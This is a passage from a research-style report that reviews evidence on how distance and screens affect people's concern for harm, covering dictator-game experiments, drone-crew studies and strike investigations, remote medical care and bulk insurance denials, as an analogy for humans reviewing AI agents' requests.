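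The survey answers do not support several obvious explanations. Participants in the video group did not think about the woman more abstractly on any of three measures, one of them using questions from the Behavior Identification Form. They felt just as accountable for their advice. They also reported putting more effort into evaluating her situation (5.91 against 5.51 on a seven-point scale) and spent a similar share of the conversation looking at her, so low effort seems an unlikely cause.

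Lee and colleagues suggest that video carries facts well but weakens the sense of another person's feelings, so people who rely on those feelings give the facts more weight. In line with this, interdependent participants reported less feeling and emotion for the woman by video than in person (5 versus 6.48), while independent participants reported about the same in both settings. The researchers acknowledged that the study was small and that a larger one might find an effect on everyone. Participants also knew that the woman was nearby, so the experiment does not test whether advice would change for someone thousands of miles away.

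### Giving less to a blurred face

The most consistent evidence comes from games with money. Content moderators can already blur disturbing images to protect themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) studied how people treat someone whose image is blurred. They used the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money, here $2, and the other has to accept the result. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen round for real.

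In the first experiment, about 200 people played ten rounds, each with a different partner. Half saw ordinary photographs of their partners and half saw faces reduced to a grid of coloured squares. Partners with blurred faces received 14 cents less on average. In a second experiment with 211 people, each player saw some blurred faces and some clear ones, and the gap was 29 cents. In the third, 200 people had a 30-second video call with each partner before deciding. A filter blurred the partner's face in some rounds, and those partners received 17 cents less. Across the three experiments, blurring made people about 15% more selfish.

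The gap may be larger in the second experiment because players saw clear and blurred faces in turn, so they could easily compare them and perhaps guess what the researchers were interested in. Players in the first experiment saw only one kind, so its gap of 14 cents is probably the safer estimate for someone who always works with the same display.

A second game produced mixed results. Players divided $2 between their partner and the World Food Programme, so they could not gain anything themselves. Blurring made no clear difference in the first experiment. In the second, players gave the charity 20 cents more when their partner was blurred. In the video experiment, they gave it 23 cents less, so blurred partners received more than clear ones. Köbis and colleagues offered possible reasons but said none was convincing.

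This inconsistency matters for oversight because an employee who approves an agent's clean-up seldom keeps the savings and is often choosing between the interests of different people. The experiments give good evidence that people are more willing to favour themselves when they can't see the other person's face, but no clear evidence that hiding the face biases them when they have nothing to gain. Keeping money is also a failure to be generous, which most people consider less serious than causing a loss.

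The Psychologist, a magazine, describes related research in which people saw another person's face either in a photograph or in a photograph of a photograph. The person seemed less real and less capable of feeling in the photograph of a photograph, and people gave them significantly less in a version of the Dictator Game.

### What a visible reaction adds

In several of these experiments, the remote participant could not clearly see how the other person reacted, because Milgram's wall and the virtual learner's curtain hid the reaction and the filter on the video calls blurred it. Lee and colleagues' participants could see the woman's face on the screen, but some seem to have felt less in response to it. A missing reaction cannot be the whole explanation, since a ladybird has no expression to read and a photograph does not respond. In those cases, the victim or partner may have seemed less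 real.

A reaction can affect caution in two ways. It can carry information, as when a scream suggests that the shocks hurt more than the experimenter admits. It can also make continuing unpleasant, even for someone who has learned nothing new. The virtual learner's protests could work only in the second way. The same is true of a clear face in the Dictator Game, because the screen already showed both players' payments.

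On a display for overseers, a sentence such as "the accountant needs these papers in April" could supply the information, but it may not produce much discomfort. A live picture of the accountant might supply less information and produce even less discomfort. The accountant does not yet know about the deletion when the overseer approves it, so the picture would show someone working contentedly at a desk.

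## Drone crews: surveys, strike records and investigations

The crew of an armed drone may watch a man for weeks, kill him from another continent and then zoom in on his body. One person flies the aircraft, and another, the sensor operator, points the camera and guides the missile. Unlike most of Milgram's teachers, who sat near someone they could not see, drone crews have a clear view of people thousands of miles away. The harm is also real, unlike Milgram's shocks. Researchers have surveyed these crews, an analyst for the US military has compared their strikes with those of manned aircraft, and investigators have reconstructed attacks that killed civilians.

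### The "PlayStation mentality"

The best-known warning about drone crews came from Philip Alston, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on Extrajudicial, Summary or Arbitrary Executions* (2010), he noted that operators worked far from the battlefield and entirely through screens and an audio feed. He thought this created "a risk of developing a 'Playstation' mentality to killing" (quoted in Kotaku, *CIA drone killings could lead to a Playstation mentality*).

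In *Distance in War*, Campo, a US Air Force officer who has flown both drones and fighters, objected that writers who described drone crews as detached from killing were guessing, because hardly anyone had studied the crews. He cites Royakkers and van Est, who wrote in 2010 that "cubicle warriors" aim at blips on a screen without being fully aware that the blips are people, and Laurie Calhoun, who compared killing by drone to shopping on Amazon.

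The warning combines two claims. One is that crews see only blips, so they lack information about whom they are killing. The other is that crews see people but treat them as figures in a game, so they give a known harm too little weight.

In *The Distance Paradox*, Lee disputes the first claim. He observed the two British squadrons that fly Reaper drones and carried out 90 interviews with their members between 2016 and 2018. He writes that aircrew had never been so far from their targets, but that the Reaper's camera at full zoom shows people about as clearly as if they were 100 yards away, roughly the range at which First World War pilots shot each other down. One sensor operator told Lee that he had helped on a school trip and, eighteen hours after getting home, was at work watching a prisoner being beheaded, unable to intervene.

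In *‘We watched his whole life unfold. . .Then you watch the death’*, Huntington and Eckert (2022) argue, much as Coeckelbergh does, that physical distance matters less when crews watch someone for days or months before striking. But when Campo interviewed 111 American pilots and sensor operators who had killed by drone, those who had tracked a target for a long time reacted much like those who had not. High-definition video made no difference either. Crews reacted most strongly when friendly troops were in danger or when a strike hurt or nearly hurt civilians.

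Almost all of Campo's interviewees (94%) described some emotional, social or mental reaction to their first kill, and about a third reported negative emotions. Among those who came straight to drones, 37% reported negative emotions, compared with 10% of former fighter and bomber pilots. This is evidence against the idea that remote killing numbs people who have never known any other kind of combat. Every interviewee rejected the comparison with video games, but this is weak evidence, since few people would tell a fellow officer that killing felt like a game.

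### Distress after a strike

*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) surveyed 715 US Air Force drone personnel who had watched at least one traumatic event as it happened. Of these, 44 (6.15%) met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The odds of meeting the criteria were higher for people who worked more than 50 hours a week, and rose with the number of times a person had seen enemy forces kill bystanders or had felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death.

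Reviews of earlier research give lower figures. *Eye in the sky* (Wallace and Costello, 2017) found rates of 2% to 5% in anonymous surveys. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences* (Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, 2023) reports recent estimates of 4% to 6% for drone pilots, compared with 4% to 18% for troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan. The 2019 figure may be higher because that survey included only people who had witnessed something traumatic.

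Medical records contain far fewer cases. In a study described by Wallace and Costello, doctors had diagnosed PTSD in only three drone pilots, a rate of 0.9 per thousand, about the same as for pilots of manned aircraft. Many cases probably go unreported. Pilots fear being grounded, and military personnel are two to four times as likely to admit to symptoms when a survey is anonymous. Distance may add to pilots' reluctance. For *A Playstation Mentality to Killing?* (2024), Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers interviewed 11 people, including military personnel, scholars and a therapist. The interviewees suggested that drone pilots are more likely to face stigma over their distress because they are so far from the fighting.

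Distress of this kind is good evidence that drone crews are emotionally affected by their work, but it is a poor measure of how careful they are before they fire. Norrholm and colleagues describe a sensor operator, whom they call Tom, who guided a missile into a farmhouse after weeks of surveillance. A wounded man then ran out of the back carrying a small child who was not moving. Tom had nightmares, felt intense guilt and began to avoid children's parties. He might have suffered just as much whether or not his crew had checked the house for children before firing.

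People can also develop PTSD from violence they had no part in deciding on. Another patient, Jane, reviewed recordings of drone accidents for safety investigations and began having nightmares in which she was present at them. Events after a strike also affect distress. Campo found that crews in squadrons that did not usually socialise after missions were over three times as likely to report negative emotions about their first strike. Squadrons may differ in other ways, but socialising after a mission cannot change how carefully someone decided to fire during it.

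A careful crew may have less to be upset about, because it calls off strikes that would have killed children. Bandura's theory is about the guilt people expect to feel, so to test it on drone crews, researchers would have to ask them before a strike what they expected to feel afterwards, and then record whether they went ahead.

Refusals come closer to measuring caution, because they happen before anyone dies. About 4% of Campo's interviewees, or four or five people, disliked killing so much that they took steps to avoid a strike. Half of them told their commanders, who moved them to other work, and half hid what they were doing. These people were reluctant to kill anyone, which is different from being careful about civilians. Campo also interviewed only people who had killed at least once, so his figure leaves out anyone who managed to avoid every strike.

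Twenty-two interviewees described stepping in to prevent a strike. They had orders to attack, but something about the target or its surroundings did not feel right, so they asked questions and then recommended or demanded another course of action. All 22 believed that obeying would almost certainly have hurt civilians or damaged property. Nobody can check what would have happened, and Campo did not ask about occasions when crews should have spoken up but did not. Still, these accounts are hard to reconcile with a general failure to think about the people on the ground.

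### Ten times as likely per attack

Larry Lewis, who spent years analyzing civilian casualties for the US military, found evidence against drone crews in a classified study of air attacks in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), a post by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, quotes the study's unclassified summary. Drone strikes caused about as many civilian casualties "per incident" as manned aircraft, but were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause them "per engagement".

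Gregory could not get the Pentagon to explain the terms "engagement" and "incident", so he asked Lewis, whose answer appears in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. An engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that hurts civilians. Drone attacks were therefore ten times as likely to hurt civilians, but the average number of civilians hurt per incident was about the same for both kinds of aircraft.

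Drones can be ten times as likely as manned aircraft to hurt civilians in any one attack and still hurt fewer civilians in total, if they make far fewer attacks. Suppose manned aircraft made 9,400 attacks, of which 94 hurt civilians, and drones made 600, of which 60 did. The risk per attack is then 1% for manned aircraft and 10% for drones. If each incident hurts four civilians on average, manned aircraft hurt 376 people and drones 240. These figures are invented, but the drones' 6% share of attacks is similar to their share of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan at the time. The Guardian reported at the time that drone strikes had "caused 10 times more civilian casualties", but a tenfold risk per attack does not imply that. Lewis told Gregory that his finding did not mean drones had hurt more civilians in total, and that he would not necessarily expect the same ratio elsewhere.

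Without the classified data, outsiders cannot tell how many strikes the ratio is based on, how uncertain it is or whether Lewis compared similar missions. A commenter on the politics blog Duck of Minerva pointed out that the two kinds of aircraft may have done different jobs. If drones more often attacked people for suspicious behaviour, while manned aircraft supported troops already in combat, the gap could have arisen even if the crews were equally careful. The bias could also run the other way, since Gregory notes that crews supporting troops under fire have less time to check for civilians.

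Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, attribute the drone casualties to several causes that Lewis found by reconstructing the incidents. Drone operators and image analysts had too little training in telling civilians from fighters and in waiting before they attacked. They also worked in a complicated network where somebody often knew a fact that would have stopped the attack if everyone had known it. Crews also paid too little attention to the area around a target. They used small weapons to limit damage, but when the first shot failed and they fired again, they could hit people who had come to help.

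These explanations mostly concern information and skill, but they don't rule out that distance affects how crews weigh harm. Lewis looked for causes that the military could fix, and a subtle change in the weight a pilot gives to a stranger's life would be hard to detect in a report. The ladybird experiments, the closest laboratory parallel, were also inconclusive.

During the American drone campaign in Pakistan, crews stayed just as far from their targets while the recorded share of strikes that killed civilians fell. Using counts by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Lewis and Vavrichek found that 64% of strikes before 2008 killed civilians, compared with 34% in 2008 and 2009 and about 13% from 2010. These figures are uncertain because there were few early strikes and outside observers often could not tell who had died. But if the trend is even roughly right, something other than physical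 distance had a large effect on how often strikes killed civilians.

Another weakness of the comparison is that it classifies attacks by the aircraft that fired, even though the crews of some manned aircraft relied on drone crews to tell them whom to attack, as in Uruzgan.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, US Special Forces soldiers and Afghan troops were waiting for daylight to search a village in Uruzgan province when they received intelligence that an attack was coming. A drone crew in Nevada noticed two vehicles driving towards the soldiers and followed them for three and a half hours. During that time, a third vehicle joined them and the convoy moved to about 12 kilometres from the soldiers. It was carrying some 30 civilians. American helicopters then fired on it, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation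 findings* (2010).

Signs that the passengers were civilians had appeared early. They had stopped to pray, and image analysts in Florida, trained to interpret the drone's video, had reported children. The analysts typed their observations into an online chat that the soldiers could not read. The soldiers heard only what the drone crew, who lacked this training, told them. Lewis and Vavrichek compare the analysts' account with the crew's.

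| What the analysts reported | What the drone crew told the soldiers |
|---|---|
| Children, also described as "adolescents" | "Teenagers", and later "military-aged males" |
| The vehicles seemed to be leaving the area | The vehicles might be moving around the soldiers' flank |
| Three possible weapons in the convoy, but no report of two in one particular vehicle | The analysts had seen two weapons in that vehicle |

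The soldiers asked for an air strike, and the helicopter pilots heard about weapons and men of fighting age but not about children. After firing, the pilots saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested they were women. The pilots stopped firing and reported possible civilian casualties. According to Gregory, other officers had been preparing to use helicopters to stop the convoy and find out who was in it.

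Military investigators found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" evidence that the convoy was harmless, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). They also criticised two command posts for failing to analyse the crew's reports and for taking 12 hours to report the likely deaths. They credited the ground commander for patiently letting the situation develop for hours, but said that poor reporting had wasted the time he gained.

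Recordings of the drone crew are a rare record of people reacting to a warning about harm. When told there were children, someone said, "I really doubt that 'children' call", and swore about it. Others said that a truck would make "a beautiful target" and that they hoped to shoot it. When the third vehicle arrived, the crew called it "guilt by association".

### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. Three days later, US forces followed a car for eight hours, believing it was part of another attack, then destroyed it with a drone strike that killed three men and seven children. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) confirmed that the car had posed no threat.

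Lieutenant General Said, who led the investigation, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. He found no violation of the law and blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs) and breakdowns in communication. According to Janes, he saw no reason to doubt the original intelligence about an attack; the error was in linking it to a particular house and car.

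Strikes based on this kind of inference have killed people elsewhere. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, found many cases in which US forces chose a target because of how people behaved. One strike in May 2017 killed two civilians, and the declassified documents gave a vehicle's speed as the reason for the strike.

In Kabul, video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. Said told reporters that the child was "100 per cent not obvious; you have to be looking for it", according to the NZ Herald. The teams operating the surveillance aircraft could have added context, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they could reach the people running the strike only through a secure chat.

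According to military documents obtained by The New York Times and cited by Common Dreams, analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and concluded within three hours that at least three children had died. Officials nevertheless said publicly that they had "no indications" of harm to civilians. The documents come from a separate investigation that the military never completed, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023).

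### Which failures were failures of concern?

The table sorts the main failures before each strike by their most likely cause.

| Failure | Who was in a position to prevent it | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan: the soldiers called for an attack without knowing about the children | The drone crew and the headquarters in Kandahar, who could both read the analysts' chat | Information loss |
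| Uruzgan: the headquarters did not correct the drone crew's account | Its own staff | Low inspection effort |
| Uruzgan: the drone crew played down the children | The crew | Underweighting, or a belief distorted by eagerness to attack |
| Kabul: the strike team did not notice the child | Anyone searching the video for civilians | Low inspection effort, under great time pressure |
| Kabul: the support teams' knowledge was slow to reach the strike team | Whoever designed the communications | Information loss |
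| Kabul: analysts linked the intelligence to the wrong car | The analysts and the strike team | A false belief about the benefit of attacking |

The Uruzgan crew is the best candidate for underweighting, because its members had heard about the children, but even their words fit other explanations. Doubting that the children were real lowers *p*, the apparent chance of harm, while wanting to shoot the truck raises *b*, the benefit the crew sees in attacking. The crew may have reasoned like the participants in Danielson and colleagues' experiments, who were quicker to take an unknown bystander for an enemy if they wanted to fire.

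Gregory argues that these crews were too close, particularly to their own side. Drone operators like to say that they are 18 inches from the battlefield, the distance from eye to screen, rather than 7,500 miles. Gregory thinks the video draws them into the situation of the troops they are protecting, so they see almost anything an Afghan does nearby as hostile. Campo's finding that danger to friendly troops produced the strongest reactions fits this account. Extra concern for one's own soldiers adds weight to the benefit of attacking, which lowers *w* even if concern for civilians stays the same.

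The last row of the table does not fit any of the three causes, because the mistake was about the benefit. The car was harmless, so the strike saved nobody. But suppose the strike team thought there was an even chance that the car carried a bomb as deadly as the one at the airport. Destroying it would then save about 90 lives on average, so an overseer who counted every life equally would have approved the strike even knowing that ten civilians would die.

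The Kabul findings therefore suggest a false belief more than a lack of concern. However, they rely heavily on what the people involved said they believed, and the full report remains classified. The failure to spot the child fits either explanation, because people who give less weight to civilian harm also have less reason to look for civilians. Said's recommendations included a way to counter confirmation bias and better checks for civilians before a strike, which should help whichever the cause was.

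### Reviewing targets that a computer has chosen

In Uruzgan and Kabul, people decided who looked suspicious. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call that the Israeli army had given much of this work in Gaza to an AI system called Lavender. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man.

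According to these officers, the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people on it would have been marked by mistake. In a 20-second check, a reviewer could catch a woman on the list but would learn almost nothing about whether a man was a militant. If the officers' account is accurate, low inspection effort was an accepted way of working rather than one officer's lapse.

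The officers also said that commanders had sometimes allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Such a rule is closer to a direct measure of *w* than a hurried check is, because whoever sets it knowingly accepts the deaths in advance. Calculating *w* would also require knowing how much the army thought it gained by killing a junior militant.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, said that analysts had to examine each target independently, and rejected the claim that it carried out strikes with excessive civilian casualties. The army and the officers who described the system agree that the database exists and that people approved the targets. The claims about the length of the reviews, the error rate and the limits on civilian deaths remain allegations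 by anonymous officers, though several of them gave similar accounts.

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that reviewers could miss errors in this kind of work. An Israeli intelligence officer described a translation program that confused the Arabic for "payment" with a similar term for part of a grenade launcher. The person checking the translation did not notice at first, and the officer said he caught the mistake only because he happened to be there. In another case, the only incriminating evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals", which turned out to list about 1,000 school pupils due to sit exams. Reviewers could listen to the original recording of an intercepted call, but this took an extra step.

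The officer's account shows how a reviewer can catch such errors by going back to the source, but not how often reviewers do so. Researchers can measure that more easily in simulated drone tasks where they control the AI's advice.

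## Remote medicine and decisions made from the file

A doctor on the telephone cannot see that a patient is pale or struggling for breath. A radiologist reads scans of people they have never met, and a doctor employed by an insurer may refuse a claim without opening the patient's record. Unlike drone crews, who work remotely to attack people, most of these doctors are trying to help. Health services keep records of what doctors prescribe and of some of their mistakes, so researchers can study whether distance changes how much risk doctors take.

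### Antibiotics by telephone

Doctors who cannot listen to a patient's chest might prescribe more antibiotics to be safe, or fewer because the patient sounds well enough. *Antibiotic prescribing in remote versus face-to-face consultations for acute respiratory infections* (Vestesson, De Corte and colleagues, 2023) examined 45,997 consultations with English family doctors between April 2021 and March 2022. Adults received antibiotics in 52% of remote consultations and 42% of face-to-face ones. For children, the figures were 42% and 43%.

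Two thirds of the adult consultations were remote, compared with just under half of the children's. Because patients seen remotely differed from those seen in person, Vestesson and colleagues adjusted for the type of infection, other illnesses, recent consultations, local COVID-19 rates and many other factors. After adjustment, an adult's odds of receiving antibiotics were 1.23 times as high in a remote consultation as in an in-person one (95% interval 1.18 to 1.29), and there was still no clear difference for children.

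In person, 42% of adults received antibiotics. After adjustment, the odds were 1.23 times as high in remote care, which corresponds to about 47%, so the adjustment removed roughly half of the ten-point gap. Medical records may not capture how ill someone sounded. If doctors asked the adults who sounded worst to come in, the remaining remote patients were healthier than the records suggest, and remote care could raise prescribing by more than the adjusted estimate.

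Vestesson and colleagues mention that doctors who cannot examine a patient may prescribe antibiotics "on the safe side", so more prescriptions need not mean that remote doctors care less about harm. Not knowing what is wrong raises *p*, the apparent chance that an untreated infection will become serious. However, overprescribing breeds resistant bacteria, which mostly harm other people in the future. A doctor who prescribes out of caution for the patient on the telephone can therefore still be careless about harm to everyone else. The study did not assess which prescriptions were appropriate.

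Bladder infections in Norway showed a different pattern. *Remote versus in-person consultations for acute cystitis* found that 76.7% of patients received antibiotics after a remote consultation, compared with 78.9% after a visit. Remote patients were 11% more likely to make contact again about the bladder infection within two weeks, but 45% less likely to make contact about a kidney infection, though neither figure is adjusted for differences between patients. A remote consultation is unlikely to prevent kidney infections, so doctors had probably seen the patients with worse symptoms in person.

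*Incidence of remote consultation on general practitioners' antibiotic prescriptions in 2021* (Rullier, Tarazona and De Bandt, 2024) found that doctors in France prescribed antibiotics in 10.41% of remote consultations and 6.77% of office visits. But the data came from only seven doctors' practices, and patients may have been more likely to choose a remote consultation when they had an infection.

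*Uses of Virtual Care in Primary Care*, a research review, describes four studies in which prescribing was similar or lower in virtual care and one in which it was higher. In one health organisation, doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics for sinusitis by text message and telephone than in person, but about as many for urinary infections. The higher rate came from telemedicine services that patients contact directly. Doctors at these services may not know the patient and may face different commercial pressures, so distance is only one possible explanation.

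The English, Norwegian and French studies all used existing records and did not randomly assign patients to remote care. Still, if distance generally made doctors less concerned about harm, they would be unlikely to prescribe more for one illness and less for another. That pattern fits better with remote doctors lacking different facts for different illnesses.

### What remote doctors miss

Rare disasters give more direct evidence of what goes wrong. In *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters*, Payne, Clarke and colleagues (2023) analysed 95 safety incidents from the United Kingdom. Sixty-nine were complaints to the health service in England, 16 were settled legal claims, and the rest came from telephone advice services. Nearly all involved telephone calls. The researchers changed case details to protect the people involved.

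Many of the incidents involved information loss. A 73-year-old woman with diabetes told her doctor's surgery that her throat hurt. The surgery told her she had a virus, and she died at home of a heart attack. Another elderly woman received laxatives for what turned out to be a trapped hernia, and died in the operating theatre. Payne and colleagues think in-person examinations would probably have revealed many of the serious conditions in their cases.

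In other cases, the clinician could have found out more over the telephone. One doctor spoke to the older sister of a 16-year-old girl who had been feverish and shaking for five days, and concluded that the girl probably had glandular fever, but the girl died of sepsis. Payne and colleagues note that a key question in such cases is why the patient cannot come to the telephone. Calls were often too short, with few questions about the patient's history.

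The first person to describe a problem could also mislead the people who dealt with it later. A pregnant woman who was leaking fluid thought it was urine, so the call handler asked a set of questions about urinary problems. Her waters had in fact broken early. The clinician who took over accepted the call handler's account, and the woman missed treatment that would have helped her premature baby. In other cases, doctors treated a provisional diagnosis from one telephone call as settled in the next.

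Remote care also affected tests and referrals. One woman received repeated courses of antibiotics for pain when urinating, but nobody sent a urine sample for testing. Some hospitals would not accept an urgent referral for suspected bowel cancer without a stool test, which delayed referrals when the doctor had not seen the patient.

Payne and colleagues also blame poor rapport, which could mean that doctors felt less concern for patients on the telephone. But patients who feel rushed also tell the doctor less. Staff shortages and high demand contributed too, and one patient died after a distracted receptionist forgot to add her to the list for an emergency call. The researchers found fewer than 100 cases despite an extensive search, and they could not be sure that remote care had caused the harm in any of them. The study had no matching set of incidents from face-to-face visits, so it can't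 show which kind of care is riskier.

The team also followed 12 general practices for two years to learn how staff prevented such incidents. In one case, a father seemed unconcerned about his sick child, but the doctor switched to video and saw that the child was struggling to breathe. In another, a man with vomiting and sinus pain wanted only painkillers but was having a heart attack. The trainee doctor thought his story did not quite make sense and insisted that he come in.

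These staff were as far from their patients as the ones who missed things, but they investigated when something did not fit. Services that had worked by telephone for years had turned this into rules, such as never assessing abdominal pain remotely and seeing a child in person if the parent rings back. These rules apply even when the doctor on duty does not feel worried, which makes them useful late in a busy shift.

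### One patient or a group

Doctors who decide for a group of patients are less close to any one of them, even if they have the same facts. In 1990, Redelmeier and Tversky reported that doctors were more likely to order an additional test and to take the time to examine the patient directly when deciding for an individual than when deciding for a group of patients with the same problem.

In one scenario, considering an individual made people less cautious. Students considered either one woman with a blood condition or many such women, and could recommend a treatment. The treatment did more good than harm on average but carried a risk of a bad outcome, much like the allergy drug in the video-advice experiment. Students who thought about one woman were more likely to recommend the treatment.

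The comparison resembles the choice between reviewing an AI agent's requests one at a time and approving them in bulk. Under the approval rule, the number of identical requests should not change the decision, because approving 100 clean-ups multiplies both the $40 saving and the $60 of expected harm by 100.

However, the harm may look different when a reviewer considers many clean-ups together. A 1% chance of an accident in one clean-up is easy to dismiss, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident in 100 clean-ups is about 63%. A reviewer who thinks about the whole batch may therefore expect somebody to lose something and become more cautious, as the students became when they thought about treating many women.

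Later research makes the direction of the effect hard to predict. In 1992, Redelmeier and Tversky found that physicians and students were more willing to recommend a risky but favourable treatment for a patient with chronic knee pain when they considered repeated treatments. DeKay and colleagues (2000) could not replicate the difference between individuals and groups. One possible reason for the conflict is that good and bad results can balance out when the same patient receives a treatment many times, but not when 100 patients each receive it once, because one patient's extra years don't help another who dies early.

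If the patients and the odds are the same in both versions, people who choose differently between them are being inconsistent. But even a reliable difference would not show which choice is right, because an extra test may save a patient or waste money that could have helped someone else. People who review real requests in bulk also tend to see fewer facts than the participants in these experiments, who read about the patients' condition in both versions. Someone who approves 100 requests at once may not read any of them.

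### A photograph beside the scan

If doctors take less care over patients they never see, showing them the patient's face might help. Turner and Hadas-Halpern (2008) tested this in *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination*, with 267 patients having CT scans at a hospital. The patient's photograph appeared automatically when a radiologist opened the file. All 15 radiologists reported feeling more empathy, and they said the photographs made them more meticulous without taking more time.

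The researchers then chose 30 scans in which the radiologists had reported an incidental finding, meaning an abnormality unrelated to the reason for the scan. Three months later, they showed the same radiologists these scans without the photographs. In 80% of cases, the radiologists did not report the incidental finding. RSNA's 2008 press release, *Patient Photos Spur Radiologist Empathy and Eye for Detail*, gives larger numbers, 318 patients and 81 scans, but reports a similar result.

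The way the researchers chose the scans could have produced much of this apparently very large effect. Suppose radiologists report a certain minor abnormality 40% of the time, with or without a photograph. If the researchers select only scans in which the abnormality was reported, the radiologists will fail to report it in 60% of those scans on the second reading. To find out what the photographs added, the researchers would have needed to show some of the scans a second time with the photograph still attached. They describe no such comparison.

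The first reading was also part of a real patient's care, while the second was for research. The photographs sometimes showed suffering or physical signs of disease, so they may have helped by giving the radiologists information. The identifiable victim effect is so small in larger studies that a face alone is unlikely to explain a change this large.

According to AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (2008), reports with patient photographs were longer and included more recommendations, but some incidental findings lead only to worry and unnecessary tests. Radiologists who report more are therefore not necessarily doing better work. A radiologist writing in Diagnostic Imaging's *Will Patient Pics Improve or Harm Interpretation Quality* asked whether photographs would make readings less impartial, since a scan does not directly show skin colour or social class.

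Later studies tested other effects of photographs. Health Imaging's *Say cheese* describes an experiment in which Tridandapani and colleagues gave 90 radiologists pairs of chest X-rays, a few of which secretly came from two different people. Photographs helped the radiologists notice the mix-ups, but a radiologist can use a face to spot the wrong patient without feeling anything for either person. Applied Radiology's *Patient photos do not impede exam interpretation productivity* reports that photographs did not slow radiologists down, and that the researchers wanted further tests in ordinary reading rooms. Neither study supports the claim that seeing a face makes radiologists search more thoroughly.

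### Refusing claims at 1.2 seconds each

Insurance doctors decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, usually without meeting the patient. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the American insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. Cigna pays the claims that pass this check and sends the rest to company doctors, called medical directors, to be refused.

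Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. According to company documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna (2023) responded that the media had misrepresented the process. It says that it applies PxDx to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, reviews the claims after patients have had their treatment, and automatically pays 94% of them. According to Cigna, doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a different diagnosis code, and most patients pay nothing extra because doctors in its network should not bill them. Cigna also says that savings go to the employers and others who fund the plans, and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

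If this is accurate, the average harm from a wrong refusal is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. The former employees' complaint could still be valid, because a system that pays 94% of claims automatically could send the other 6% to doctors who do not look at them.

### Why the doctors did not look

Cigna's medical directors worked just as far from patients before PxDx, so the system, and not any change in distance, led them to spend 1.2 seconds on a claim. Former executives said that a nurse would normally screen a claim before a medical director reviewed it, and that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. For cheap tests, paying the claim had cost Cigna less than checking it. PxDx made refusal cheap by removing the check.

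Several features of the system might explain the speed. The file was closed, so a careful doctor had to take the extra step of opening it. Former doctors said the claims sent for refusal lacked even basic information such as the patient's sex. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Refusals also saved the company money, whoever eventually benefited from the savings.

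Cigna's doctors also worked under time pressure on cases they did not refuse in bulk. According to a 2024 ProPublica report reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group, dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that this was too little time to do the cases well. A target like this may make doctors read a file too quickly, but it is still about 200 times as long as they spent on the average PxDx refusal.

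One patient's claim suggests that reading the file can correct a wrong denial but does not always do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that showed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna used PxDx to deny the claim. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records did not show a previous deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the records and found that the test had been necessary.

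The second doctor referred to the records in the letter and still reached the same decision as the software. That decision may have reflected company policy, an incentive to agree with a colleague or an honest medical opinion. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* argues that the case was a poor example, although its writer has little doubt that insurers refuse claims they should pay. Whoever was right about the test, making reviewers open the file will not necessarily change their decisions.

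More senior Cigna officials had considered the harm in 2014, when they were deciding whether to add a test for nerve damage to the list. According to estimates in a presentation, this would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. The presentation also included a warning that patients might have to pay more and would have "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. These officials knowingly accepted a harm to save money, so they are a better example of possible underweighting than the doctors who clicked. But they may also have believed that most of the refused tests were useless, and if that was true, the refusals did little medical harm.

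Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it could expect few of the system's mistakes to be corrected that way. A company that treats a refusal as correct because no one appealed it will overestimate how accurate its reviewers are. To isolate the effect of leaving the patient's record unopened, an insurer could keep the same doctors, targets and pay, open the record automatically for a random half of the claims, and have outside doctors check both sets of decisions.

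### What the court and the states require

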